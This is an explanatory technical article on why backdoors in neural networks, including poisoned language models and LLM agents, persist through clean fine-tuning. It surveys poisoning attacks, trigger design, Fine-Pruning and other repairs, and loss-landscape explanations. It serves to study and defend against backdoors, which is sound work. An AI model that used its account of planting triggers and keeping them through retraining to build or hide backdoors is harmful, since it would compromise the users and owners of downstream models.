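# Why backdoors in neural networks survive training on clean data

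## Backdoors and what later training can change

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained network. When a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the network gives an output that an attacker picked in advance. On other inputs, it behaves normally. Backdoors matter because most people who use a network did not train it from scratch. They download one that somebody else trained, or rely on data that somebody else wrote, and then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on their own examples. The hidden rule often survives even when they fine-tune on clean data (correctly labelled examples without the trigger), and researchers have proposed several explanations since 2018.

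### How a network acquires a hidden rule

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used handwritten digits to build what became the standard image example of a backdoor. The bottom-right corner of these images is always dark. They copied some of the training images, brightened a pixel or a small pattern of pixels in that corner, and changed the labels on the copies, so that a 0 was labeled 1, a 1 was labeled 2, and so on. Then they trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies together. It misread 0.48% of normal digits, against 0.50% for a network trained only on the originals, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with a bright corner. The network learned this rule from the training data, because only the corner pixels separated the copies from the originals, and any weights that got both right had to use them.

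In text, the equivalent trigger is a rare word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used letter strings such as "cf" that rarely occur in English prose. Their classifier of film reviews gave a review of a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% chance of being positive. Adding "cf" before "lifeless" raised that to 100%. A common word would make a poor trigger because it would activate the backdoor in unrelated sentences and ordinary training would probably overwrite it.

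The attack on digits still worked when the altered copies made up only 10% of the training data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and repairs, tested shares from 10% down to 0.1%. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

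The clean examples in such a mixture can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the false label 7, alongside correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. That figure rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 plain, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data. They suggest that because the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4 in the poisoned examples, the original data doesn't show which of the two accounts for the label, and the plain digits then indicate that it is the patch. The result is not direct evidence about later fine-tuning, since the clean and poisoned data were used in the same training, but it does weaken the idea that clean examples naturally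 counteract poisoned ones.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored network gives the attacker's output, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker needs both to be high, since a drop in clean accuracy would alert the owner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies small language models in which a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before a question makes the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. In these models, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at its normal level of about 0.88.

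### What one training step changes

A network computes in layers. If the vector a holds the numbers that come out of one layer, the next layer produces

a′ = φ(Wa + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of further adjustable constants (biases, which count among the weights from here on), and φ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of a′ is the output of one neuron. The most common choice for φ in image networks has been the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is negative therefore outputs exactly zero.

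Training needs a measure of error. The loss ℓ(f(x; θ), y) compares the network's output on an input x with the label y, where θ stands for all the weights together. It is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. The loss on a set of n examples is the average

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ; θ), yⱼ).

The gradient ∇L(θ) has one entry for each weight, and the entry tells how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

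θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

with a small number η, the learning rate, that sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples and the next step uses another batch.

Because the loss is an average, its gradient is an average too. Each example in the batch contributes its own gradient, and a weight moves only if at least one of those contributions is not zero. (Momentum, a common refinement that carries part of earlier steps forward, makes no difference to a weight that has had no gradient in any batch.) For a single ReLU neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the chain rule of calculus gives the contribution of one example to the gradient of the weight wₖ as a product:

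(effect of the neuron's output on the loss) × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not) × xₖ

If any factor is zero, the example doesn't change that weight. In the digits example, if the network's first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, a pixel that is black in every clean image always gives xₖ = 0, so training on clean images never changes its weight. This argument applies less clearly to the network Gu and colleagues used, which was convolutional and so applies the same few weights at every position in the image. Kurita and colleagues relied on a similar fact about text, that the numbers representing a rare word get almost no gradient from data in which the word hardly appears.

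The factor for the effect on the loss can also be close to zero because the network already handles the example well. Wu and colleagues suspect this is why fine-tuning sometimes worked better against heavier poisoning in their benchmark. In the case they examined, a network trained with 5% poisoned data classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which then barely changed the network's activity. A network trained with 10% poisoned data classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activity much more and weakened the backdoor.

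Weight decay is the exception to all this. Many training recipes shrink every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, whatever the data:

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight without any gradient then drifts towards zero. It does so slowly. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, ordinary values for an image classifier, plain gradient descent needs about 139,000 steps to halve such a weight, far more than a usual fine-tuning run.

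### Two losses over the same weights

All the weights of a network can be treated as the coordinates of one point. A network with a million weights is then a point in a million-dimensional space, called weight space, and a loss gives every point a height. Training moves the weights downhill on the resulting surface from wherever they start. When someone fine-tunes a network supplied by an attacker, the attacker has chosen the starting point. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) concluded early on, in *Fine-Pruning*, that a backdoor could survive fine-tuning if the attacker supplied weights close to a low point where the network still had the backdoor.

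Two surfaces lie over this space, and Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, define them side by side. Write Δ for the trigger, x + Δ for an input that contains it, and ŷ for the attacker's label. Then

clean loss = average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

backdoor loss = average of ℓ(f(x + Δ; θ), ŷ)

with both averages over clean examples (x, y). A low backdoor loss means a working backdoor. An ideal repair would push the clean loss down and the backdoor loss up. But the person doing the repair knows neither Δ nor ŷ and can compute only the clean loss, so that is all that ordinary fine-tuning minimises. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with four different backdoors, using all the clean data they had, the clean loss fell each time. The backdoor loss stayed low in three of the four.

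The clean loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on clean inputs, so two networks that give the same output on every clean input have the same clean loss, even if one has a backdoor and the other has none. The clean loss alone therefore cannot distinguish them, and more clean data does not help as long as the trigger never appears in it. Tests on clean inputs have the same limitation, as Gu and colleagues pointed out about validation images. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

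Real networks never agree exactly, of course, and two points at the same height can have quite different ground around them. How much that matters depends on the shape of the surface. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, worked out a case in which fine-tuning is certain to succeed. They assumed that the loss is strongly convex, roughly a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Formally, there is a number σ > 0 such that any two points θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy

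(∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)) · (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ σ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

If θ₁ and θ₂ are both minima, both gradients are zero, so the left side is zero and θ₁ and θ₂ must be the same point. A bowl-shaped loss therefore has only one minimum. Clean fine-tuning reaches it from any starting point, though Li and colleagues prove that a larger poisoned share can require more steps. Fine-tuning therefore removes the backdoor if the network at that minimum doesn't have one.

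Deep networks do not have losses of this kind. If a weight gets no gradient from any clean example, and still gets none after a small change, the clean loss is flat in that direction, so many different networks have the same clean loss. The theorem is still useful because it shows which assumptions must fail for a backdoor to last.

### What decides whether the backdoor survives

Gradient descent on clean data has no specific tendency to remove or preserve a backdoor. But fine-tuning changes many weights, and if the backdoor depends on some of them, those changes could break it by accident.

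Later training removes some backdoors but only slightly weakens others. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored networks in 2018, attack success fell from 99.1% to 92.1% for traffic signs, from 77% to 43.5% for spoken digits, and from 100% to 0% for faces. Li and colleagues repeatedly updated image classifiers on slowly drifting data, with weight decay, and saw backdoors fade gradually. Souly and colleagues also found a slow decline when they continued training a poisoned language model on clean text.

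Two 2026 studies of language models that act as software agents seem to conflict on whether backdoors survive clean training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Subsequent reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for completed tasks, changed those figures by at most one percentage point. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor much earlier, in 0.1% of the text from which the model first learned language. After each of three successive stages of clean training, attack success in their largest model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols.

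Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Zhan and colleagues let the model answer each prompt once, while Hu and colleagues count a success if any of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. A command that appeared in 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about 93% under the 32-attempt rule. The two papers' results may therefore be closer than their headline numbers, but scoring doesn't explain the gap between Hu and colleagues' own two triggers or the gap between faces and traffic signs in 2018.

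The oldest proposed explanation for whether a backdoor survives involves silent neurons, which output zero on every clean input and so get no gradient from clean data. Work on mode connectivity, the finding that paths of low loss often join separately trained networks, suggests that backdoored and repaired networks can lie in one connected region with no downhill slope from the first to the second. Another explanation is that triggers lie along input directions that clean data barely use, so the weights that respond to those directions hardly change. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) offers an explanation based on curvature, meaning how quickly a loss rises around a minimum, and claims that the clean loss is less smooth around backdoored weights than around clean ones. A proposal from 2024 compares the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses. If they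 are nearly at right angles, a small step that lowers the clean loss barely changes the backdoor loss.

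## Neurons that stay silent on clean data (from 2018)

The oldest explanation for why fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2018, is that clean data cannot change neurons that only the trigger activates. Gu and colleagues had already noticed that triggered digits and traffic signs activated neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in networks for faces and speech.

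### Why a silent neuron gets no gradient

Take one ReLU neuron somewhere in a network. It has inputs x₁, x₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, and a bias b, so its weighted sum and output are

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

a = max(0, z).

The output a goes on to the neurons of the next layer. Let vₘ be the weight on the connection to neuron m of that layer, and let δₘ be the rate at which the loss rises with that neuron's own weighted sum. For a single example, the gradient of an incoming weight is the product given earlier, and the chain rule gives similar ones for the bias and the outgoing weights:

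gradient of wₖ = (Σ δₘvₘ) × 1[z > 0] × xₖ

gradient of b = (Σ δₘvₘ) × 1[z > 0]

gradient of vₘ = δₘ × a

where 1[z > 0] is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. When z is negative, this factor is zero, so the incoming weights and the bias get no gradient. The output a is zero as well, so the outgoing weights get none either. If z is negative for every clean input, the average over the clean data is exactly zero, however large the clean loss is.

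A neuron with two inputs is enough to see this at work. Suppose its output is

ReLU(x + 5t − 3)

where x is an ordinary feature between 0 and 1, and t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On clean inputs the sum is x − 3, which lies between −3 and −2, so the neuron is silent. On triggered inputs the sum is x + 2 and the neuron outputs a number between 2 and 3. If an outgoing weight of 4 connects it to the score for the attacker's label, the trigger adds 8 to 12 to that score, and clean inputs add nothing. No clean input gives any gradient to the four constants involved (1, 5, −3 and 4).

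If the bias is −0.5 instead of −3, a clean input with x = 0.8 gives a sum of 0.3, so the neuron is active. Suppose this input belongs to another class and the network gives the attacker's label a probability of 10%. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label), δ is then 0.1. The gradient is 0.1 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the weight on x, 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the bias and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the outgoing weight. The gradient for the weight on t is still zero, because t is zero in all clean data.

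The neuron now receives a gradient again, but this may not remove the backdoor. As long as the clean inputs that activate the neuron belong to other classes, each step lowers the bias and the weight on x. Suppose the bias reaches −0.75 and the weight reaches 0.75. The largest sum any clean input can produce is then 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the neuron is silent on clean data again and its gradient is zero. The backdoor is hardly weaker, because a triggered input still produces 0.75x + 4.25, which is at least 4.25, compared with at least 4.5 before fine-tuning.

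Even if clean data cannot change the backdoor neurons, the backdoor may not survive. A neuron in the first layer takes its inputs straight from the data, so if it is silent at the start of fine-tuning, it stays silent. But a deeper neuron takes its inputs from earlier neurons, which fine-tuning changes. Suppose those changes halve the trigger's signal, so that t is 0.5 rather than 1 on triggered inputs. The sum in the original example becomes x − 0.5, and the neuron's output falls from between 2 and 3 to at most 0.5. The backdoor has then probably stopped working, even though the neuron's own weights are the same.

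### Weight decay, smooth activations and normalisation

Weight decay shrinks weights even without a gradient, but it does little to a neuron like this one. If decay has multiplied the weights and the bias by a factor c, the sum is c(x + 5t − 3), which has the same sign as before, so the neuron stays silent on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. Its effect on the score is multiplied by c², because the outgoing weight shrinks too. At the ordinary settings used earlier, halving that effect takes about 69,000 steps, half as many as it takes to halve a single weight. Some training recipes exempt biases from decay. In that case, the trigger's signal shrinks while the threshold stays fixed, and for x = 0 the neuron stops responding to the trigger once c drops below 0.6, after about 102,000 steps.

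Other activation functions give a silent neuron's incoming weights a small gradient instead of exactly zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope, commonly 0.01, so the incoming weights of a neuron with a negative sum get 1% of the gradient they would otherwise get. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, has a slope between about −0.09 and −0.01 for sums from −3 to −2. With functions like these, clean data change the neuron slowly, so the length of fine-tuning matters, and it may need to be very long. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies networks that learn from rewards and not backdoors, reports that leaky ReLU reduced the number of inactive neurons only slightly.

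Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, can make a bigger difference. During training, it subtracts the batch mean from each neuron's sum, divides by the batch standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, then passes the result to the ReLU. When the finished network is in use, stored running averages replace these batch statistics. Suppose that a tenth of the original training inputs had the trigger and that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then x + 5t has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.53. With γ = 1 and β = −0.5, clean inputs end up between −1.15 and −0.5, so the neuron is silent on all of them, and triggered inputs end up above 2.

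In a batch of clean fine-tuning data, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation only 0.29. The same weights now map clean inputs to values between −2.23 and 1.23. More than a third of these inputs activate the neuron, so it receives a gradient again before any weight has changed. This happens only if the layer uses the new batches' statistics, and some people keep the stored ones during fine-tuning. The stored statistics also contain traces of the backdoor. *PBP* (2024), a repair method for malware classifiers, trains a clean network to match the means and variances stored in the backdoored one, and treats the neurons that change most as likely backdoor neurons.

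### The evidence from 2018

Liu and colleagues studied three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, a speech recogniser classified each digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them. They ran clean validation inputs through each network, recorded the average output of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and then pruned (removed) neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average.

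Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and removing them changed neither clean accuracy nor attack success. The next neurons responded only to triggered inputs, and removing them sharply reduced attack success while clean accuracy held. This drop came after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Pruning then reached the neurons the network uses for clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell. An owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell when attack success falls, but can stop pruning when clean accuracy has dropped by 4%. Stopping there left attack success at 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

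This is good evidence that these backdoors depended on neurons with low activity on clean data. It is not yet evidence about gradients, since removing a neuron and failing to train it are different things. For that, Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning after pruning, the combination they named Fine-Pruning. They also built a second version of each backdoor in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. A shared neuron can still carry a backdoor, for instance by responding more strongly when the trigger is present. Since clean inputs activate these neurons, fine-tuning should be able to change them. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

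| Backdoor and repair | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no repair | 100 | 77 | 99.1 |
| Standard, fine-tuning | 0 | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Standard, pruning then fine-tuning | 0 | 2 | 28.8 |
| Shared neurons, no repair | 99.8 | 78 | 89.9 |
| Shared neurons, fine-tuning | 0 | 52 | 41.9 |
| Shared neurons, pruning then fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 36.6 |

None of these repairs lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The figures for traffic signs understate how well the repairs worked, because any wrong answer on a sign with a Post-it note counted as a success for the attacker.

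The standard backdoors for speech and traffic signs fit the explanation. Fine-tuning alone left much of the backdoor in place, and removing the low-activity neurons first made a large difference. The face network does not fit, because fine-tuning alone removed its backdoor completely, with no change in clean accuracy, even though its backdoor neurons were supposed to get no gradient. Liu and colleagues used this network to illustrate backdoor neurons, which stand out clearly in their plot of average activity. Perhaps the neurons were not completely silent, or perhaps fine-tuning changed earlier or later layers enough to disable the backdoor. Liu and colleagues published average activities for only one layer and no gradients, so their data are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

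The shared-neuron backdoors are a second test, with mixed results. For traffic signs, fine-tuning reduced attack success by 48 percentage points when neurons were shared and by only 7 when they were not, as expected. For speech, the reductions were 26 points when neurons were shared and 33.5 when they were not, the opposite of what was expected. For faces, fine-tuning removed both versions of the backdoor, so there was no difference to compare. Each result comes from a single trained network, so chance differences between training runs might explain the speech result, and might equally explain part of the agreement elsewhere.

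### Low average activity is not silence

The derivation assumes a neuron that is off for every clean input. The pruning experiments ranked neurons by average activity, and low average activity is a much weaker condition. If the example neuron has a bias of −0.99 and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the neuron is active on 1% of clean inputs and its average output is 0.00005. Pruning by average activity would remove it early. But on the inputs that do activate it, its bias gets the full gradient, because the formula depends on whether the neuron is active and not on how strongly. The difference between these conditions is larger in convolutional layers, where pruning treats a filter as one neuron. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at many positions in the image, and activity at a single position is enough to give those weights a gradient.

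Liu and colleagues defined a dormant neuron as one whose output equals zero and argued that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. In their discussion, however, they made the weaker claim that the gradients of backdoor neurons are "close to 0".

*PRIME* (2026) directly compared neurons' activity with their gradients in a network that learns to control drones for emergency communications. In three of its four hidden layers, more neurons had low activity than had low gradients throughout training. This is partly because the thresholds differed, with activity counted as low below 0.5 and gradients only below 0.08 on the same scale. But some neurons with outputs near zero still had large gradients. This network had no planted backdoor, however.

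Studies of backdoored networks usually measure how much a trigger changes each neuron's output. *UNIT* (2024) compared the outputs of backdoor neurons in an image classifier on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs and found much higher values with the trigger. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted how much adding the trigger changed the output of each of 512 neurons, for a dozen kinds of backdoor. Some neurons in the backdoored networks changed far more than those in a clean network. Both results confirm that triggers strongly affect particular neurons, but neither tests whether those neurons are silent on clean data. A neuron that goes from 0 to 3 shows the same change as one that goes from 2 to 5, even though the second is active on clean data and so receives a gradient from it.

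### Backdoors in neurons that clean inputs use

Siddharth Garg, who had helped develop Fine-Pruning, later published evidence against its main assumption. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) retrained the sunglasses backdoor, varying settings such as learning rate, batch size and initial weights. In some of the resulting networks, the backdoor neurons also responded to clean inputs. Whether a backdoor uses silent neurons therefore depends on training details unrelated to the trigger.

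Veldanda and Garg then tried Fine-Pruning on nine backdoors. It worked on only one, even when they counted any attack success rate below 20% as a repair. It lowered attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97% for a sunglasses trigger, and from 99.82% to 99.69% for a Post-it note on traffic signs. They had searched for the training settings that made each attack most effective, so these are harder cases than typical.

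Pruning fails in networks whose backdoor neurons respond to clean inputs, because it removes the neurons least active on clean data first and damages the network before it reaches the backdoor neurons. But Fine-Pruning ends with fine-tuning, and a neuron that clean inputs activate gets a gradient. If the silent-neuron explanation were enough, fine-tuning should have removed the backdoor. When the backdoor survives in these networks, something other than a missing gradient must protect it. The example neuron with the raised bias shows one way this can happen, because training on clean data adjusted its response to clean inputs but left its response to the trigger almost intact.

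Shared neurons turned out to be common. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, set the weights of one filter at a time to zero and recorded two numbers:

clean loss change = clean loss without the filter − clean loss with it

backdoor loss change = backdoor loss without the filter − backdoor loss with it

A positive number means that the filter was helping with that task. Across six kinds of backdoor in an 18-layer image classifier, they found filters where both numbers were positive, so removing one harmed both normal classification and the backdoor. They suggest that such a filter may still contain separate weights for the two tasks. This would explain why filters involved in the backdoor tended to have larger weights than clean filters that mattered equally to clean accuracy.

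*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) makes the same point about spiking networks, whose neurons emit pulses. It plants backdoors through examples that keep their correct labels. Pruning neurons in order of their firing rate on clean data, up to a loss of 4 points in clean accuracy, left attack success unchanged in three of the tested combinations of data and network. Among the other combinations, the largest drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. The paper argues that poisoning data does not edit the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. That cannot be the whole reason, because Gu and colleagues also planted their backdoors purely through data and found neurons that only the trigger activated. Correct labels may matter more, since the network then sees the trigger only together with genuine features of the target class.

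### Gradients measured in backdoored networks

The most direct test would be to measure the gradients that clean data produce in a network's backdoor neurons. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) did something close to this in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*. They sorted the neurons of backdoored speech recognisers by the same two loss changes and computed each group's gradients on 50 clean recordings, for two kinds of backdoor. On most recordings, the neurons that served the backdoor had larger gradients than those that served only normal recognition, which is the opposite of what the silent-neuron explanation requires.

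This measurement can't rule out silent backdoor neurons, however, because Zhou and colleagues counted a neuron as a backdoor neuron only if removing it raised the backdoor loss and lowered the clean loss. Removing a neuron that is silent on all clean inputs leaves the clean loss unchanged, so they would not have counted it. The measurement does show that many neurons involved in these backdoors get gradients from clean data. But gradients on single recordings can be large and still cancel out in the average that fine-tuning follows.

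Their results with Fine-Pruning fit better with the idea that the backdoor and the normal task share neurons. On one type of network, Fine-Pruning cut average attack success from 91.7% to 25.0%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 94.5% to 31.6%. On another, attack success stayed at 79.6% even though clean accuracy fell to 70.9%.

For image classifiers, the evidence comes from unlearning, which means changing a network's weights to raise its loss. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) made backdoored classifiers unlearn clean images until the classifiers did no better than guessing. For each neuron, they added up the absolute changes in its weights. The neurons that changed most were largely the same ones that changed most when the networks unlearned triggered images instead. The neurons of backdoored networks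 also had larger gradients during clean unlearning than those of a clean network.

Unlearning and fine-tuning start from the same gradient but move in opposite directions along it, so a neuron with exactly zero gradient would not change in the first step of either. But unlearning soon changes the network so much that it makes many mistakes and its gradients become large, and Lin and colleagues averaged over a full pass through the data. Their measurements are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gradients in ordinary fine-tuning, though they do show that training on clean data can change the weights of backdoor neurons. Ranking neurons by these weight changes also identified the ones that respond most to the trigger better than Fine-Pruning's method of ranking them by low activity on clean data.

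A second experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with silent neurons. In four backdoored networks, Lin and colleagues set the most-changed weights to zero until attack success was 0%, which lowered clean accuracy to between 81% and 83%. Fine-tuning on clean data alone then raised accuracy to about 91% and attack success to 1.7%, 5.6%, 6.4% and 7.6%. The effect is small. A ten-class classifier that gets 9% of images wrong puts roughly 1% of images into any particular wrong class, so the 1.7% is close to ordinary error, but the other three figures are well above it. If these backdoors had depended only on neurons that stay silent on clean data, fine-tuning on clean data should not have restored any part of them.

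### Does pruning first still help?

Removing silent neurons before fine-tuning helped a great deal in 2018, but in later comparisons it usually made things worse. If silent neurons were what protects a backdoor, removing them should help, or at least do no harm.

Lin and colleagues tested both repairs on eight kinds of backdoor in classifiers of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset). On average, attacks still succeeded 34.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 54.7% after Fine-Pruning. Fine-Pruning did worse on six of the eight. When the trigger was a simple patch, attacks succeeded 57.1% of the time after Fine-Pruning and 1.5% after fine-tuning alone. On a second dataset with 200 classes, the averages were 65.1% and 40.9%.

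Xu and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 with twelve kinds of backdoor. Attack success averaged 43% after fine-tuning alone and 56% after Fine-Pruning, even though Fine-Pruning used five times as much clean data. Seven backdoors kept more than 60% attack success after Fine-Pruning, and five did after fine-tuning alone. These comparisons are not perfectly controlled because each repair used its own default settings, which could make pruning look harmful when it has no effect. Still, neither study supports the idea that low-activity neurons are the main obstacle.

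One of the twelve attacks is closer to the textbook case. The attacker sets weights by hand, rather than training the backdoor in, so that the trigger acts through a single neuron in each layer except the last. Pruning should be ideal against such a backdoor, and Fine-Pruning did reduce attack success from 100% to 0.03%. If clean inputs never activated this path, fine-tuning alone should have left it untouched, but it reduced attack success to 10.1%. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether clean inputs activated the path. Their networks used batch normalisation, so new batch statistics could have disturbed it even if no gradient reached it.

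Fine-Pruning also did better than fine-tuning in both studies against triggers that differ from image to image, but only by a couple of points. Later work on gradient angles examines why pruning works better against some triggers than others.

### Making clean inputs activate the backdoor

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, tried to base a repair on the central idea of 2018. They wrote that clean fine-tuning fails because it does not activate the backdoor, so they looked for small changes to the weights that would make clean inputs activate it. For each neuron, they multiplied the incoming weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, choosing small values of δ and ξ that made the clean loss as high as possible. They call these changes neuron noise. The noise made a backdoored network classify clean images from every class as the attacker's label, whereas in a clean network it caused relatively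 few errors, which did not favor any particular label.

Their repair then minimises two losses at once, the clean loss of the network as it is and half the clean loss of the network with the noise added. The network thus has to give the right label even when noise pushes it towards the attacker's. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 5% of the clean data, with the same small learning rate and 25 passes through the data:

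| Backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.4 | 87.8 | 2.0 |
| Faint overlaid image | 100 | 99.99 | 4.1 |
| Slight warping | 99.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Different trigger for each image | 97.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Altered colour depth | 99.9 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

The numbers are attack success in per cent. Noise made a large difference for the patch and the overlaid image. Ordinary fine-tuning had already worked against the other three backdoors, so the claim that it fails because clean data don't activate the backdoor doesn't apply to them. The success of the noise doesn't prove the claim for the first two either, because training against the worst nearby weights also changes a network in other ways. One of these is how flat the loss is around the network's weights, which is the basis of a separate explanation.

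The noise results may even be evidence that backdoor neurons are not completely silent on clean data. In the original example, the neuron has a bias of −3, and the most favourable clean input has x = 1. If noise raises the weight on x by a fraction ε and shrinks the bias by the same fraction, the sum is (1 + ε) − 3(1 − ε), which is positive only if ε is more than 0.5. The neuron's weight and bias must therefore change by over 50% before any clean input activates it. With a bias of −0.5, clean inputs already activate the neuron, and even the smallest amount of this noise raises its output. The comparison with a deep network is rough, because noise in earlier layers adds up. But if small changes are enough to make clean inputs trigger a backdoor, its neurons are probably close to or above their thresholds on clean data.

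A further problem is that results vary widely between studies. Compared with the 87.8% for the patch here, fine-tuning against a patch backdoor on the same dataset left 1.5% in Lin and colleagues' study and 44.0% in the 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues. All three studies used 18-layer networks of nearly the same design, but they differed in the amount of clean data and in other settings. Xu and colleagues used 1% of the training set, and the other two studies used 5%.

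*TARE* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the downsides of repairs, confirms that such results can vary widely. After fine-tuning with the settings of the benchmark BackdoorBench, attacks succeeded an average of 1.5% of the time on backdoors installed with the benchmark's own code, and 36.9% on backdoors the study's researchers had installed themselves. For another attack in the benchmark, neither fine-tuning nor Fine-Pruning removed the backdoor in any of eight runs.

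One repair in the same study trains the backdoored network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. At first this failed in all 14 networks, because the researchers had mistakenly fine-tuned the copy at a learning rate that left its backdoor intact. With a copy that had lost its backdoor, the repair worked in 13 of the 14. The learning rate makes no difference when a gradient is zero, so a backdoor that survives fine-tuning at one rate and disappears at another must depend, at least in part, on weights that clean data do change.

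## Low-loss paths between backdoored and repaired models (2020–2023)

Fine-tuning changes many of the weights behind a backdoor, so silent neurons cannot be the whole reason that backdoors survive. Backdoors might also survive because every path from the backdoored weights to weights without the backdoor passes through networks that do badly on clean data. Gradient descent would not cross such a barrier. Work on mode connectivity, which searches for low-loss paths between networks, made it possible to look for one.

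### How to find a path between two networks

Suppose someone trains the same network design twice from different random starting weights. The results are two points in weight space, w₁ and w₂, both with a low loss. The obvious route between them is the straight line

(1 − t)w₁ + tw₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that the error along this line is usually high. Halfway between two 16-layer classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, the test error reached 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. For two newer designs, the worst errors on the line were 80% and 66%. Part of the trouble, as Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so averaging two networks can mix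 unrelated neurons.

Garipov and colleagues replaced the line with a curve that can bend around the high ground. They used a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)c + t²w₂

The control point c is itself a full set of weights, as large as w₁ or w₂. At t = 0 the formula gives w₁, at t = 1 it gives w₂, and in between it gives a mixture of all three. If c lies exactly halfway between the ends, the curve is the straight line. If it lies a distance d away from the halfway point, then

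φ(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂ + 2t(1 − t)d

where d is a vector in weight space. The curve is furthest from the line at t = 0.5, where the gap is half of d. The whole curve lies in a single plane, as Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson note in *Visualizing Mode Connectivity*, even though weight space has millions of dimensions.

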